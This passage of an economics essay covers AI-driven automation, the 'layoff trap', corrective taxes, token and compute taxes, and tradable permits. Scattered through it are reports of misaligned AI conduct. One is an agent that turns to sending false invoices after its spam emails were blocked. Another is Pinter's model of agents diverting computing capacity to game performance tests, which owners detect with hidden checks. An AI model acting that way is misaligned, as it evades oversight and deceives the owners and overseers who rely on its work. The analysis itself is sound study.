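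Cheaper AI doesn't change the gap in the example between the number of tasks each firm automates and the number that would maximize the firms' total profit. If the cost of AI falls from 0.3 to 0.1, both numbers rise by 20. The gap widens if AI produces more than a worker, because each firm hopes to take sales from its rivals. Suppose buyers other than the sector's own workers spend 1,000 on its products, and AI produces 10 percent more per task than a worker. Each firm then automates about 78 tasks instead of 65. All the firms expand equally, so none gains market share, and the number that maximizes their total profit stays at 35. The tax needed to bring automation down to that number rises from 0.30 to about 0.45 per task.

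Falling wages should slow automation, since it saves less when workers are cheap. If wages halved to 0.5, firms would automate 17.5 tasks and the best number would be 2.5, so the gap between the two would shrink from 30 to 15. At a wage of about 0.32, no firm would automate anything, but workers would earn hardly more than the cost of the software that could replace them.

### What each remedy changes

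A remedy closes the gap only if it makes a firm take into account the sales its rivals lose. The table shows how several remedies work in the example with seven firms.

| Measure | Tasks each firm automates | Jointly best number | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| Basic income | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| Profit tax | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| Retraining that raises recovered income from 30% to 60% | 67.1 | 50 | 17.1 |
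| Workers receive half of all profits | 63.6 | 35 | 28.6 |
| Four of the seven firms cooperate | 50 (members), 65 (others) | 35 | 15 (members), 30 (others) |
| Tax of 0.30 per automated task | 35 | 35 | 0 |

A basic income pays everyone the same amount, employed or not. It adds a constant to the sector's sales, so it doesn't change what a firm saves or loses by automating one more task. It could still make up for lost sales. When every firm automates 65 tasks, the sector loses about 159 in sales, which payments of about 319 would restore if people spent half of the money there. Falk and Tsoukalas say their result does not cover every kind of basic income. Payments that went only to laid-off workers would raise η and narrow the gap, as retraining does.

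A profit tax fails for a similar reason. If automating the next task adds 0.10 to profit, a 50 percent tax reduces that gain to 0.05, and the firm still automates it. Faivre and Cen also note that a profit tax doesn't target the replacement of workers, and suggest taxing companies' use of AI instead. They call a payroll tax the most natural fit conceptually, but an ordinary payroll tax on the remaining staff would make it more profitable to replace them. In the example, a tax of 0.10 on each task done by a worker would raise the number of automated tasks from 65 to 75.

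Retraining reduces the harm each layoff does. Firms then automate slightly more, but the best level of automation rises much more. If laid-off workers moved to better-paid jobs, η, the share of lost income they recover, would exceed 1, and automation would increase consumer spending. Firms would then automate too little, and the right correction would be a subsidy for automation.

Giving workers a share of profits has only a small effect on automation. Workers spend some of that income in the sector, so each firm bears a little more of the damage from layoffs. But even if workers received all the profits, firms would still automate about 61 tasks. No firm would adopt such a scheme voluntarily, because it would get back only 0.07 in sales for each unit of profit it gave its workers.

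An agreement among some of the firms helps outsiders most. If four firms maximise their joint profit, each gains 2.8 over no automation, while the three outsiders each gain 4.6 without giving anything up. If all seven agree, each gains 6.1, but a firm that secretly went back to automating 65 tasks would gain 10.6. Falk and Tsoukalas assume that firms cannot see how much their rivals automate, and that automation is hard to reverse, so punishment for cheating would come too late. An agreement that all seven firms could monitor and enforce would close the gap, so private bargaining fails partly because of these assumptions and partly because of the firms' incentives. Severance pay negotiated with a firm's own workers only narrows the gap, since rival firms outside the negotiation lose most of the sales.

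The tax of 0.30 per task charges each firm for the sales its rivals lose, ℓ(1 − 1/N). Automating a task then saves a firm 0.7 − 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.35 before integration costs, and the firm stops at 35 tasks. But it pays 10.5 in tax and gains only 6.1 from automation, so it is worse off than without the tax. Owners benefit only if the government returns the money in amounts that don't depend on how much each firm automates.

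The government could give the tax revenue to laid-off workers instead. This would raise η, so each layoff would destroy fewer sales and the tax should fall. Repeating the calculation until the tax and the payments match gives a tax of 0.21, with each firm automating 45.5 tasks. Falk and Tsoukalas warn that generous payments may also weaken people's incentive to retrain.

A subsidy of 0.30 for every task that a worker still does would have the same effect on a firm's choice as the automation tax, because the firm would give up the subsidy on each task it automated. The claim that the tax is the only full correction is therefore too strong. The subsidy would cost the government 19.5 per firm in the example, whereas the tax raises money.

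### When full automation is best

As AI gets easier to use, the trap gets worse at first but can then disappear. If the integration cost k falls from 1 to 0.65, firms automate all 100 tasks, although automating about 54 would maximize their total profit. Once k is below 0.35, automating all 100 also maximizes their total profit.

At k = 0.3, each firm gains 20 from automating everything, while its former workers lose 70. A planner who valued the workers' income would still object. Falk and Tsoukalas also consider a more extreme limit, in which AI saves so much that even this planner would automate everything. There is then no excess automation for a tax to correct, and the remaining problem is that people without wages have little to live on.

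In this limit they recommend the two measures that failed earlier, a tax on profits and a basic income. The tax would not distort the choice between workers and AI, because firms would no longer have that choice, and the basic income would give people money to spend. Anton Korinek takes this possibility seriously, and expects that "labor itself becomes optional" if developers build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across almost all work (Fortune, 2026). A government would have to recognise which stage the economy had reached, since the same profit tax would not reduce excess automation during the transition.

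### Whether the lost spending is really lost

In the basic model, excessive automation doesn't reduce output, because a task yields the same amount whether a worker or AI does it, and firms sell everything they make. With outside spending of 1,000, buyers pay 1,350 for 700 products when nobody automates, or about 1.93 each. After each firm automates 65 tasks, they pay 1,191 for the same 700 products, or about 1.70 each. The 159 that firms lose in sales is money buyers no longer have to pay. Laid-off workers can afford fewer of the products, and other people get more of them.

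The loss of customers looks like a pecuniary effect, a transfer through prices rather than waste. Falk and Tsoukalas measure losses in money income, and they concede that when AI is more productive, this measure understates the gain from lower prices. Their case for a corrective tax is stronger if prices don't fall enough, so that products go unsold and people who want to work can't find jobs.

The economist Brian Albrecht makes a related objection in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, a response to Citrini Research's fictional account of an AI-driven economic crisis. His argument applies here too. Every dollar of output is somebody's income, so if workers' share of income falls from 56 to 46 percent, the difference goes to owners of capital. They spend some of it and save the rest, and their savings finance investment.

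Falk and Tsoukalas answer in an appendix that wealthy owners already have most of the ordinary goods they want. Their extra income goes to luxuries, savings and assets, and a mass-market firm can't quickly switch its factories and brands to luxury goods. This explains why supermarkets might lose sales, but gains by luxury firms such as yacht builders can offset those losses. To show that the whole economy loses, Falk and Tsoukalas need some of the money not to be spent in any sector.

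Their basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. If owners spent half of their profits there, the gap in the example would shrink only from 30 to about 26 tasks. Across the whole economy, however, Bigot and Espic estimate that stock-market wealth accounted for about half of the 2 percent growth in American consumption in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *AI Investment Pullback Could Slow U.S. Consumption Through Falling Stock Values* (2026). This is evidence against assuming that owners spend little, but spending that depends on share prices can fall quickly when those prices fall.

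Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that the interest rate is the most serious difficulty for the argument that automation removes customers. When automation moves income to people who save more, interest rates should fall until businesses and other households borrow and spend the extra savings. If rates can fall far enough, total spending recovers and standard theory gives no reason for a corrective tax. Falk and Tsoukalas say the loss is real if rates are already near zero, or if laid-off workers cannot borrow against their future earnings.

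Only the first condition clearly stops total spending from recovering. The second leaves laid-off workers poorer than they need to be and may justify help for them, but the central bank might still keep total spending up by encouraging other people to spend more. Greenwald and Stiglitz's theorem, which Falk and Tsoukalas rely on here, doesn't show that the right remedy is a tax on automation equal to ℓ(1 − 1/N).

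The choice matters because a mistaken tax can do as much damage as the trap. If all the lost spending comes back, ℓ is effectively zero and firms choose 70 automated tasks, which is also the best number. A tax of 0.30 would then cut this to 40 and waste 4.5 per firm, the same amount that is lost without a tax if Falk and Tsoukalas are right.

### An automation slump

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026), a working paper from Pompeu Fabra University, includes the interest rate, which the layoff trap model leaves out. It models a whole economy in which workers spend everything they earn, while owners of capital save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Automation increases what the economy can produce but moves income from workers to owners. Because wages adjust slowly, weak spending can cause unemployment.

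In one numerical example, owners' share of income rises from 40 to 43 percent, and the economy's productive capacity grows by 10 percent. If the central bank holds the inflation-adjusted interest rate constant, output falls to 0.40/0.43 of its old level, a drop of 7 percent. Workers' income falls by nearly 12 percent because they also receive a smaller share of that output. If the central bank keeps everyone employed, output eventually rises by the full 10 percent, and workers' consumption drops at first but later exceeds its old level.

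Two things can prevent the central bank from maintaining full employment. In the early years, automation reduces the demand for workers, so full employment requires lower real wages. Employers seldom cut pay in money terms, so real wages fall through higher prices, and the bank has to tolerate some inflation. Later, once firms have built most of the new equipment, investment slows and the interest rate needed for full employment falls. In a version of the example where safe bonds initially pay 0.5 percent, that rate eventually drops below zero, and the central bank cannot set its rate that low.

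In a reply to the Citrini story posted on Finviz, the commentator MacDonell said that the United States was far from such a limit and its central bank still had room to cut rates. That weakens the case for an automation tax now. But in Fornaro and Wolf's example, the limit arrives only after an investment boom, so room to cut rates during the boom is weak evidence of room in the years that follow.

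Fornaro and Wolf recommend employment subsidies or lower labour taxes to support the central bank. A subsidy makes workers cheaper to employ, which holds down prices, and raises their income, which supports spending. Fornaro and Wolf assume the subsidy is too small to change which tasks firms automate. In the layoff model, a larger subsidy would also reduce automation. This would be useful in a slump but wasteful if the central bank had already restored full employment.

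They say they are not predicting a slump, or even calling it the most likely outcome. Their result also depends on AI mainly replacing workers. If AI speeds up scientific discovery, people may expect higher incomes and spend more straight away.

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas imagines a more extreme case, in which 100 workers and 10 owners on an island live on fish and coconuts. Once machines do all the work, the workers have no income to buy food, and the owners each want only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. The machines therefore produce 200 items a day, although they could produce 10,000.

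In a numerical example, output starts at 100 and workers receive 60 percent of it. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive, and owners spend 20 cents. Together they also spend a fixed 38 regardless of income, which rises to 40 when AI makes goods cheaper. If workers' share of income falls to 5 percent, 23.5 cents of each extra dollar is spent, and spending supports an output of only 40/(1 − 0.235), or about 52. When Imas adds investment, weak sales discourage firms from building new equipment, and output falls to about 37.

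Imas still thinks a shrinking economy is unlikely, because automation will probably be gradual, people keep finding new things to want, and governments would respond before matters got that bad. The conclusion depends mostly on these reasons, since in the numerical example, with the same rise in fixed spending, output would shrink if workers' share fell only from 60 percent to just below 57. Imas would rather give everyone a stake in a national investment fund than tax AI companies, since the fund would support spending without discouraging investment. In the layoff model, payments from such a fund would work like a basic income, supporting sales without changing each firm's decision.

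### What has happened to jobs and earnings

AI had not yet caused large-scale layoffs by late 2026. Cameron (2026) reports in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* that Goldman Sachs economists expect AI to affect jobs more after 2027. In an October analysis, Yale's Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no clear link between AI use and employment (EconoTimes, *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, 2026). Young workers may be an exception. Fortune describes a Stanford study in which employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to other workers after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Entry-level jobs increased where AI helped people do their work.

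How much spending disappears when employment falls depends on what laid-off workers earn afterwards. Evidence on this is scarce for AI, and Falk and Tsoukalas rely on evidence from older layoffs. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993) that long-serving workers who left struggling firms earned about 25 percent less per year even in the long run. This loss is severe but much smaller than the 70 percent in the example. If laid-off workers recovered 75 percent of their income, the gap would shrink from 30 tasks to about 11, and the right tax from 0.30 to about 0.11. The 25 percent estimate would be too low for AI layoffs if, as Faivre and Cen fear, AI makes it harder to change jobs.

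The assumption that all firms are the same size also affects the tax. A firm with 40 percent of the sector's sales bears 40 percent of the sales lost through its automation. In the example, it would automate 56 tasks, and the right tax for it would be 0.21. A firm with 10 percent of sales would automate 66.5 tasks, and the right tax for it would be 0.315. A uniform tax would therefore be too high for large firms or too low for small ones.

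Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits in industries that are laying off many workers, since cheaper technology would normally raise profits. They propose starting with customer support, software services and the back offices of banks. Falling profits could also come from ordinary price competition, so researchers would need to show that the firms lost sales because laid-off workers were spending less.

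## Corrective taxes

The tax on automated tasks in the layoff model is a corrective tax, a remedy that economists propose for externalities in general. Such a tax charges a firm the amount that each unit of a harmful activity costs other people. An agent that pursues only its owner's profit then has the same reason to hold back as one that cares about the people it harms, without any change to its instructions.

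### How a tax changes what a firm does

In the river example, where each unit costs the residents 4, a firm that uses q units and pays a tax of t on each one keeps

aq − q²/2 − tq.

Another unit now adds a − q − t to the firm's profit, so the firm stops at q = a − t. With a tax of 4, the five firms with a = 12 use 8 units each and the other five use 4 each, which is the best outcome for firms and residents together. The agents still maximise profit, but any unit worth less than 4 to the owner now loses money.

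| | No tax | Tax of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total use | 100 | 60 |
| Each firm with a = 12 keeps | 72 | 32 |
| Each firm with a = 8 keeps | 32 | 8 |
| All ten firms keep | 520 | 200 |
| Cost to residents | 400 | 240 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 240 |
| Total for everyone | 120 | 200 |

The government collects 240, exactly what the residents still lose, so it could compensate them in full. It should pay them a fixed sum, because if it paid for whatever harm they suffered, they would have no reason to buy a filter that removed the harm for 50.

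The owners lose 320 from the tax, even though everyone together gains 80, so they have a strong reason to oppose it. The government could win some of them over by returning the revenue to the firms in equal payments of 24. A firm with a = 8 would then be as well off as before the tax, and a firm with a = 12 would lose only 16. Total use would stay at 60, because the payment doesn't depend on how much a firm uses.

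The tax should cover only the part of the cost that a firm doesn't already bear. When the ten firms share the harm among themselves, each already bears 0.4 of the 4, so the right tax is 3.6.

### Why a rough tax does most of the work

A government will seldom know the harm exactly. If it sets the tax at 3 instead of 4, each firm uses one unit too many. That unit is worth 3.5 to the firm on average and costs the residents 4, so the loss is 0.5 per firm and 5 across the ten firms, compared with 80 if there were no tax. More generally, a tax of t leaves a loss of 5(4 − t)², as long as t is no higher than 8.

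| Tax per unit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total use | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| Deadweight loss | 80 | 45 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 80 |

The first unit of tax recovers 35 and the fourth only 5. Falk and Tsoukalas make the same point about their automation tax, where the loss also grows with the square of the error. But a tax of 8 wastes as much as no tax at all, so a government that doesn't know the right rate can't solve the problem by setting a very high one.

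### What the tax authority must know and observe

The authority has to know how much each unit harms the residents and how many units each firm uses. It doesn't have to know a, the value of the resource to each firm, because each firm takes that into account when deciding how much to use. This helps with automated firms, whose plans may exist only in instructions that no official reads.

The harm per unit is harder to determine if it changes with total use. Suppose another unit costs the residents X/15 when total use is X. At the unregulated 100 units this is 6.67, and a tax of that size would cut use to 33, below the best total, which is still 60. The authority could find the right tax by trial and error, repeatedly resetting it to the current cost of another unit. At 33 units that cost is only 2.22, so the authority would lower the tax. Later resets would move the tax above and below the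 right level, 4, by less each time.

Harm per unit can also differ from firm to firm. Suppose the harm to residents is 6 for each unit taken by a firm with a = 12 and 2 for each unit taken by a firm with a = 8. A uniform tax of 4 then leaves a loss of 20, compared with 100 without a tax.

The taxed activity is sometimes easy to measure. Faivre and Cen point out that utilities already meter water and electricity, but separating AI from other uses is much harder. For example, electricity used to produce search results may also indirectly produce training data for AI models. Email providers could count messages. If a spam email takes ten seconds to delete and people's time is worth $18 an hour, the right tax is five cents per message, and the 2,797 messages in the Bottleneck Labs test would have cost their senders about $140.

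A corrective tax also works only if agents respond to money. On the crowded road, agents passed up a chance to save more than an hour, so a toll might not have changed their behavior either.

### How far carbon taxes have cut emissions

Carbon taxes are probably the best test of whether corrective taxes work in practice. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations on the effectiveness of carbon pricing* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt et al., 2024) combined 80 evaluations of 21 carbon pricing schemes. At least 17 of the schemes reduced emissions. The statistically significant reductions ranged from 5 to 21 percent, or 4 to 15 percent after correcting for publication bias. Most prices were low, and some schemes were trading systems rather than taxes.

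In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Europe's Carbon Taxes*, Metcalf and Stock (2023) estimated that a tax of $40 per ton covering 30 percent of a country's emissions reduces its total emissions by 4 to 6 percent. If the whole reduction comes from the taxed sectors, their emissions fall by 13 to 20 percent. They found no robust evidence that the taxes reduced employment or economic growth.

*Carbon Taxes and CO2 Emissions* (Andersson 2019) found that Swedish transport emissions fell by almost 11 percent after the country introduced a carbon tax and extended value-added tax to fuel. Drivers responded about three times as strongly to the carbon tax as to ordinary changes in the price of petrol. They may have noticed the tax more, or expected it to last. An automated agent that looks only at today's total price would not show this extra response, though it might react to the price faster than a driver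 who has to buy a new car to use less fuel.

These studies show that firms and households respond to a tax on harm, but not that any country has found the right rate.

### Firms that already produce too little

In *External Diseconomies, Corrective Taxes, and Market Structure* (1969), James Buchanan argued that a tax equal to the harm a firm causes can make matters worse if the firm has market power. A monopolist already produces less than competing firms would, to keep its price high, and the tax reduces its output further.

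Suppose buyers value the next unit of a product at 20 − Q when firms already sell Q units. Each unit costs 4 to make and causes 4 of harm to outsiders, so the best output is 12 units.

| | Output | Total value after all costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competing firms, no tax | 16 | 64 |
| Competing firms, tax of 4 | 12 | 72 |
| Monopolist, no tax | 8 | 64 |
| Monopolist, tax of 4 | 6 | 54 |

The tax improves the competitive market and damages the monopoly. The monopolist's output was already too low, even counting the harm.

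There are two good replies. First, if the harm is large enough, even a monopolist produces too much. With harm of 12 per unit, the best output is 4, and a tax of 8 reduces the monopolist's output to that level. The tax is lower than the harm because the monopolist already restricts output. Second, a tax on harm can lead the monopolist to remove the harm rather than cut output. If removing it costs 1 per unit, a tax of 4 makes this worthwhile. The monopolist then produces 7.5 units cleanly, and the total rises from 64 to about 84.

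Buchanan's objection is therefore strongest when the government taxes output because it can't measure the harm. The objection could apply to taxes on AI services, since a few developers supply most of the leading models and may already charge well above cost.

### Harms that a price handles badly

A tax lets a firm do harm if it pays, which is reasonable when the gain exceeds the harm and money can make up for the loss. Money can't make leaked medical records private again, and Faivre and Cen consider rights-based harms such as privacy loss and discrimination poor candidates for taxation. For harm that is hard to reverse, they recommend charging for an earlier step that the firm can still avoid. A tax on each use of a powerful model, for example, comes too late if the developer has already released the model without safeguards and anybody can copy it.

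A tax also lets the firms decide how much water they use in total. If copied agents all overestimated the value of the water by 2, as in the earlier example, they would use 80 units instead of 60 under a tax of 4, and might empty the river permanently. A fixed limit on total use would prevent this.

Firms may avoid a tax by moving, relabelling what they do or switching to another harmful activity. If a country taxes its river at 4, a firm with a = 12 keeps 32 there but could keep 72 in a country without a tax, so it will leave if moving costs less than 40. In the earlier example of two countries, the firm would have gained only 8 by leaving the river with an untaxed limit of 8 units. Paying each firm that stays 24 would reduce the gain from leaving the taxed river to 16. Switching to another activity is harder to prevent. When its emails were blocked, Qwen 3.8 turned to false invoices, and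 a tax on emails alone might have had the same effect.

Critics also say that firms treat a tax as a fee and carry on as before. Faivre and Cen reply that this is partly the purpose of a tax, which discourages an activity without forbidding it. The firms in the river example still use 60 units, each worth at least 4 to them. The criticism is right if the tax is too low, or if the act is a wrong that nobody should be able to pay to commit. The false invoices should be banned, however much an agent would pay to send them.

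A price can also weaken people's sense of obligation. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes Israeli day-care centres that began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, and lateness stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. An automated firm has few people whose sense of obligation a tax could weaken, so the effect may be smaller there. But an owner who had told the agents not to send spam might delete that instruction once the firm could legally send spam by paying a tax.

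### Taxing a risk that people disagree about

The river tax charges for certain harm, but the harm from a new AI system often depends on chance, and experts disagree about the odds. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a developer that chooses how far to depart from existing algorithms. A larger departure makes the algorithm more useful to its buyers but makes its effects on everybody else less certain. The developer bears only a small share of these effects, so it will release some algorithms that do more harm than good.

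The government can tax the actual harm afterwards or the expected harm in advance. Suppose a product brings in 1,000 and has a 10 percent chance of causing damage of 20,000. The expected damage is 2,000, so the developer shouldn't release it. A tax on actual damage deters a developer that can pay 20,000. But a developer that can lose no more than its revenue of 1,000 expects to pay only 100, so it releases the product. This problem would be common among small automated firms, which may own little that a court or tax office could seize.

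An advance tax of 2,000 stops the release even if the developer has no other assets. But in nine cases out of ten, the tax would charge for damage that never happens, and Guerreiro and colleagues expect this to make the tax hard to enforce.

Disagreement between developers and the regulator about the risk causes further trouble. A developer that puts the chance of damage at 1 percent expects a 20,000 tax on actual damage to cost it 200, so it releases the product even if it could pay the full amount. An advance tax based on the regulator's estimate would still prevent the release. Guerreiro and colleagues derive a correction for the difference in beliefs, but note that developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. They conclude that corrective taxes are "unworkable in an AI context".

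This seems too strong for the decision to release a finished product. In their formula for the advance tax, the correction applies only to the harm that the developer itself suffers, a tiny share of the total in a country of millions. Disagreement matters more when the developer decides what to build. An optimistic developer expects tests to go well and the later tax to be low, so it builds something riskier than the regulator would choose. The regulator also has to quantify a risk on which Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of neural networks, hold very different views.

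Guerreiro and colleagues prefer testing and approval. If an algorithm's effects are uncertain, the regulator first lets a small group use it, then allows or forbids a wider release. In the 2024 revision of the paper, developers under this policy could still build algorithms that were too risky. In the latest version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) conclude that the two-stage policy achieves the best outcome for society.

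### Taxes on electricity, computing and tokens

Proposals to tax AI differ in how closely the thing they tax is tied to the harm. Faivre and Cen compare several taxes on data centres. A tax on electricity use encourages a company to use less, while a tax on reserved capacity encourages it to predict its needs better. In Ohio, households risked paying for capacity that data centres had reserved and might never use, so a tax on reserved capacity would be more closely tied to that harm. Virginia's lawmakers chose to tax electricity use, and theirs appears to be the first American tax tied directly to the electricity that data centres consume.

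Small differences in the design of a tax or credit can change what companies do. Faivre and Cen consider tax credits for companies that pay the writers and artists whose work trains their models. A credit based on the amount paid would encourage a few large licensing deals, whereas one based on the number of people paid would encourage many small payments. A tax on all model training could discourage companies from adapting a general model to their own needs, even when this makes it better or safer. Faivre and Cen also want taxes to fund regulators and support people harmed by AI. A tax on profits can raise money for both without being tied to any particular harm.

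*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists data centre electricity, carbon emissions and the number of computing operations as things a corrective tax could cover. The number of operations is a poor measure of emissions, because the same calculation emits more carbon on coal power than on hydroelectric power, and a tax on operations gives a company no reason to switch to cleaner power. Jiang (2026), in *Revisiting the Missed Pigouvian Opportunity of the First Industrial Revolution*, proposes taxing AI's carbon emissions directly. Where electricity already carries a carbon tax, however, this would tax the same emissions twice, a risk that Faivre and Cen point out for environmental taxes on AI in general.

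A token tax is a charge on each token that a model processes or produces. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose that providers add it as a surcharge when they sell use of a model. The three propose the tax to protect government revenue, living standards and citizens' influence as AI replaces workers, and argue that governments could enforce it through existing controls on computing.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) would tax tokens only when people buy them for their own use, and exempt business use as value-added taxes do. The exemption makes sense for their main purpose, which is to raise revenue without distorting how firms produce, but it leaves out the tokens that automated firms would use. The tax therefore wouldn't discourage those firms from polluting a river or sending spam.

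Even a per-token tax on businesses would track most harms poorly. The newsletter The AI Daily Brief reports David Friedman's objection that a million tokens might produce spam or valuable legal analysis. If a spam email takes 100 tokens to write and costs its reader five cents of time, a tax that covered the harm would have to be $500 per million tokens, and a lawyer using AI for legal analysis would pay the same rate. Friedman also notes that providers divide text into tokens differently, and that Mandarin takes two to three times as many tokens as English for the same content, so a flat tax on the same content would vary by provider and language.

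Korinek and Lockwood see one corrective use for such taxes. A tax on robots, computing or tokens could encourage developers to build technology that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. They draw on work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, in which the benefit comes from innovation's effect on wages. This is a pecuniary effect, and correcting it is worthwhile only because taxing the winners and paying the losers is costly. The correction stops working once human labour has lost most of its value.

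Korinek and Lockwood also consider an economy closer to Critch's production web, in which AI systems own all the capital and spend nothing on people. A consumption tax then raises almost no revenue, so the government has to tax the capital itself. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree. In their simplest version, the best tax rate is 1 − β, where β is the weight people give to next year's consumption relative to this year's. If β is 0.96, the government takes 4 percent of the capital each year and leaves the rest to grow. The tax pays people a share of the output but doesn't stop the companies from using up water or farmland, and it works only if the government can still collect it.

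### Agents that divert computing capacity

A tax on computing capacity may be useful if nobody can see what agents do with it. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose agents are not fully aligned with their owners. Each agent divides its firm's computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing performance tests without doing the work the tests are supposed to measure. The agent values both the firm's expected profit and its own score on the unauthorised task. The more capacity the agents divert in total, the more likely a shared disaster is to destroy part of everyone's income.

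Market prices partly restrain the agents. When they divert capacity, workers have less AI help, so firms want to hire fewer of them and wages fall. The remaining useful capacity becomes more valuable because it is scarcer and the labour used with it is cheaper. In one of Pinter's numerical examples, if agents diverted half the capacity, output would fall by 13 percent, but another unit of useful capacity would be worth 74 percent more. This gives any agent that cares at all about profit more reason to return capacity to useful work.

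Shared risk weakens this restraint because a disaster destroys the firms' income but not the agents' scores. In the same example, a disaster destroys 99 percent of output, and its probability is 92 percent if agents divert half the capacity. Once the agents allow for this risk, another unit of useful work is worth 84 percent less than if nobody diverted anything. Diversion can therefore encourage more diversion, and the example has two stable outcomes, with agents diverting about 3 percent of capacity in one and 87 percent in the other.

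These numbers are illustrative. Pinter also asked four language models for plausible values, and their central answers implied a single outcome with little diversion. This is weak evidence because it relies on AI models to judge how far AI agents can be trusted.

In an economy with one sector, owners install too much capacity. Each owner knows that the firm's own agent will waste some of it, but ignores the effects on everyone else. When all firms expand, wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and leads agents to divert more. The extra diversion also makes a disaster more likely. A small cut in capacity by all firms therefore makes people better off.

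With two sectors, more capacity in one can reduce diversion in the other. Suppose final products combine software with devices, and software agents divert 61 percent of their capacity while device agents divert only 0.25 percent. If device makers install more capacity, they make more devices. Software then becomes relatively scarce, its price rises, and software agents do more useful work. The table shows the effects per unit of a very small charge on installed capacity when the government returns the revenue to households in fixed payments.

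| Charge on | Software capacity | Device capacity | Total diversion | Human welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | −0.440 | +0.019 | −0.279 | +0.029 |
| Devices | +0.021 | −0.484 | +0.024 | −0.007 |
| Both | −0.419 | −0.465 | −0.256 | +0.022 |

A charge on software reduces capacity where agents waste most of it, whereas a charge on devices reduces capacity where they waste almost none. The charge on devices also makes software less scarce, which leads the software agents to divert more.

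The charge on both sectors is safer for a government that can't tell them apart. It raised welfare in all 27 combinations of agents' rewards that Pinter tried. The case for exempting devices also disappears if buyers can easily substitute one product for the other. But the gain is small. A charge equal to 10 percent of the average cost of installing another unit raises welfare by as much as a 0.047 percent increase in consumption would.

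The charge is blunt because it applies equally to useful and diverted capacity. Owners pay it when they install the capacity, so it gives the agents no reason to behave differently. Pinter finds that owners can do better by shifting some spending from capacity to checks on what the agents do, such as hidden tests. If all firms make a small shift, useful output stays about the same while diversion and the risk of disaster fall.

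### Agents trained under a learned tax

In *LOPT*, Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023) had a program learn what taxes to set. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, and added a "tax planner" that observes the whole game and every agent's action. The planner taxes some agents' rewards, pays allowances to others, and learns to maximise the agents' total reward while keeping taxes and allowances roughly in balance.

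In one game, agents try to leave a locked room. An agent gets a reward of 10 for going through the door, but only if enough others pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1. With two players, the highest possible combined reward is 9. Agents trained to maximise only their own rewards never learned to cooperate, because each waited for another to pull the lever. With the tax planner, agents reached the highest combined reward in games with two and three players. The planner taxed the agent that left and rewarded those that pulled the lever.

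A harder game resembles the river. Agents earn 1 for each apple they pick, but apples stop growing if waste builds up in the water, and agents earn nothing for removing it. With the planner, two agents did nearly as well as possible. With five agents on a larger map, two became full-time pickers and paid heavy taxes, one became a full-time cleaner whose income came from the planner's allowances, and two did some of each.

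This supports the idea that self-interested learners will cooperate if their rewards reflect the harm and good they do to others. But the planner has advantages that a tax authority lacks. It has access to every action, and it can measure each agent's gains and losses exactly from the game's scores. It also changes the agents' rewards during training. A government could change an automated firm's rewards only indirectly, by taxing the owner and relying on the owner's agents to respond.

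*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two charges for agents that deal with one another. One is a tax on every payment between agents, which discourages harmless trades along with harmful ones. The other makes each agent bear a share ρ of the expected harm from a deal, from none at ρ = 0 to all at ρ = 1. Only the second charge is necessarily based on the expected harm. In the river example, ρ = 0.75 would be equivalent to a tax of 3. To apply the second charge, the operator of a trading platform would first have to estimate the harm from each deal.

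## Quotas and tradable permits

A tax sets the price of a harm and lets firms choose the amount. A quota limits the amount, either for each firm or in total. A government can also divide a total limit into tradable permits for one unit each, which firms buy and sell at a market price. A government that knew everything about the firms and the harm could reach the best outcome with any of these rules. In practice, the choice matters because the government has to set the rule before it knows how much the firms will want to use.

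### Three ways to reach 60 units

In the river example, where each unit of water used costs the residents 4, the best total use is 60 units, and a tax of 4 per unit leads the firms to use that amount. The simplest quota would allow each of the ten firms 6 units. The last unit is then worth 6 to a firm with a = 12 but only 2 to a firm with a = 8, so some of the water goes to firms that value it less. The combined value for firms and residents is 180, compared with 120 without any rule and 200 at best.

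Quotas of 8 and 4 units would remove this loss of 20, but the government would have to know which quota each firm should get. A firm with a = 8 would earn 32 instead of 24 if it posed as the other type, and its agents could write a convincing application in minutes.

Suppose the government gives each firm six permits and lets them trade. At a price of p, a firm wants to hold a − p permits, so the ten firms together want 100 − 10p. When p is 4, this equals the 60 permits issued. Each firm with a = 12 buys two permits from a firm with a = 8. The last permit is then worth 4 to every firm, so nobody gains from another trade.

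| | Tax of 4 | Quota of 6 each | 60 permits, 6 to each firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use by each firm with a = 12 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Use by each firm with a = 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Each firm with a = 12 keeps | 32 | 54 | 56 |
| Each firm with a = 8 keeps | 8 | 30 | 32 |
| Government revenue | 240 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for everyone | 200 | 180 | 200 |

The government never has to learn any individual firm's a, but it has to know the sum of the ten values to choose the number 60. A tax authority doesn't need that sum if the harm per unit is constant.

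The Canadian economist John Dales proposed permit markets for water pollution in *Pollution, Property and Prices* (1968). Four years later, David Montgomery proved that, under ideal conditions, a permit market meets its cap at the lowest cost, no matter who first receives the permits.

### Who receives the permits

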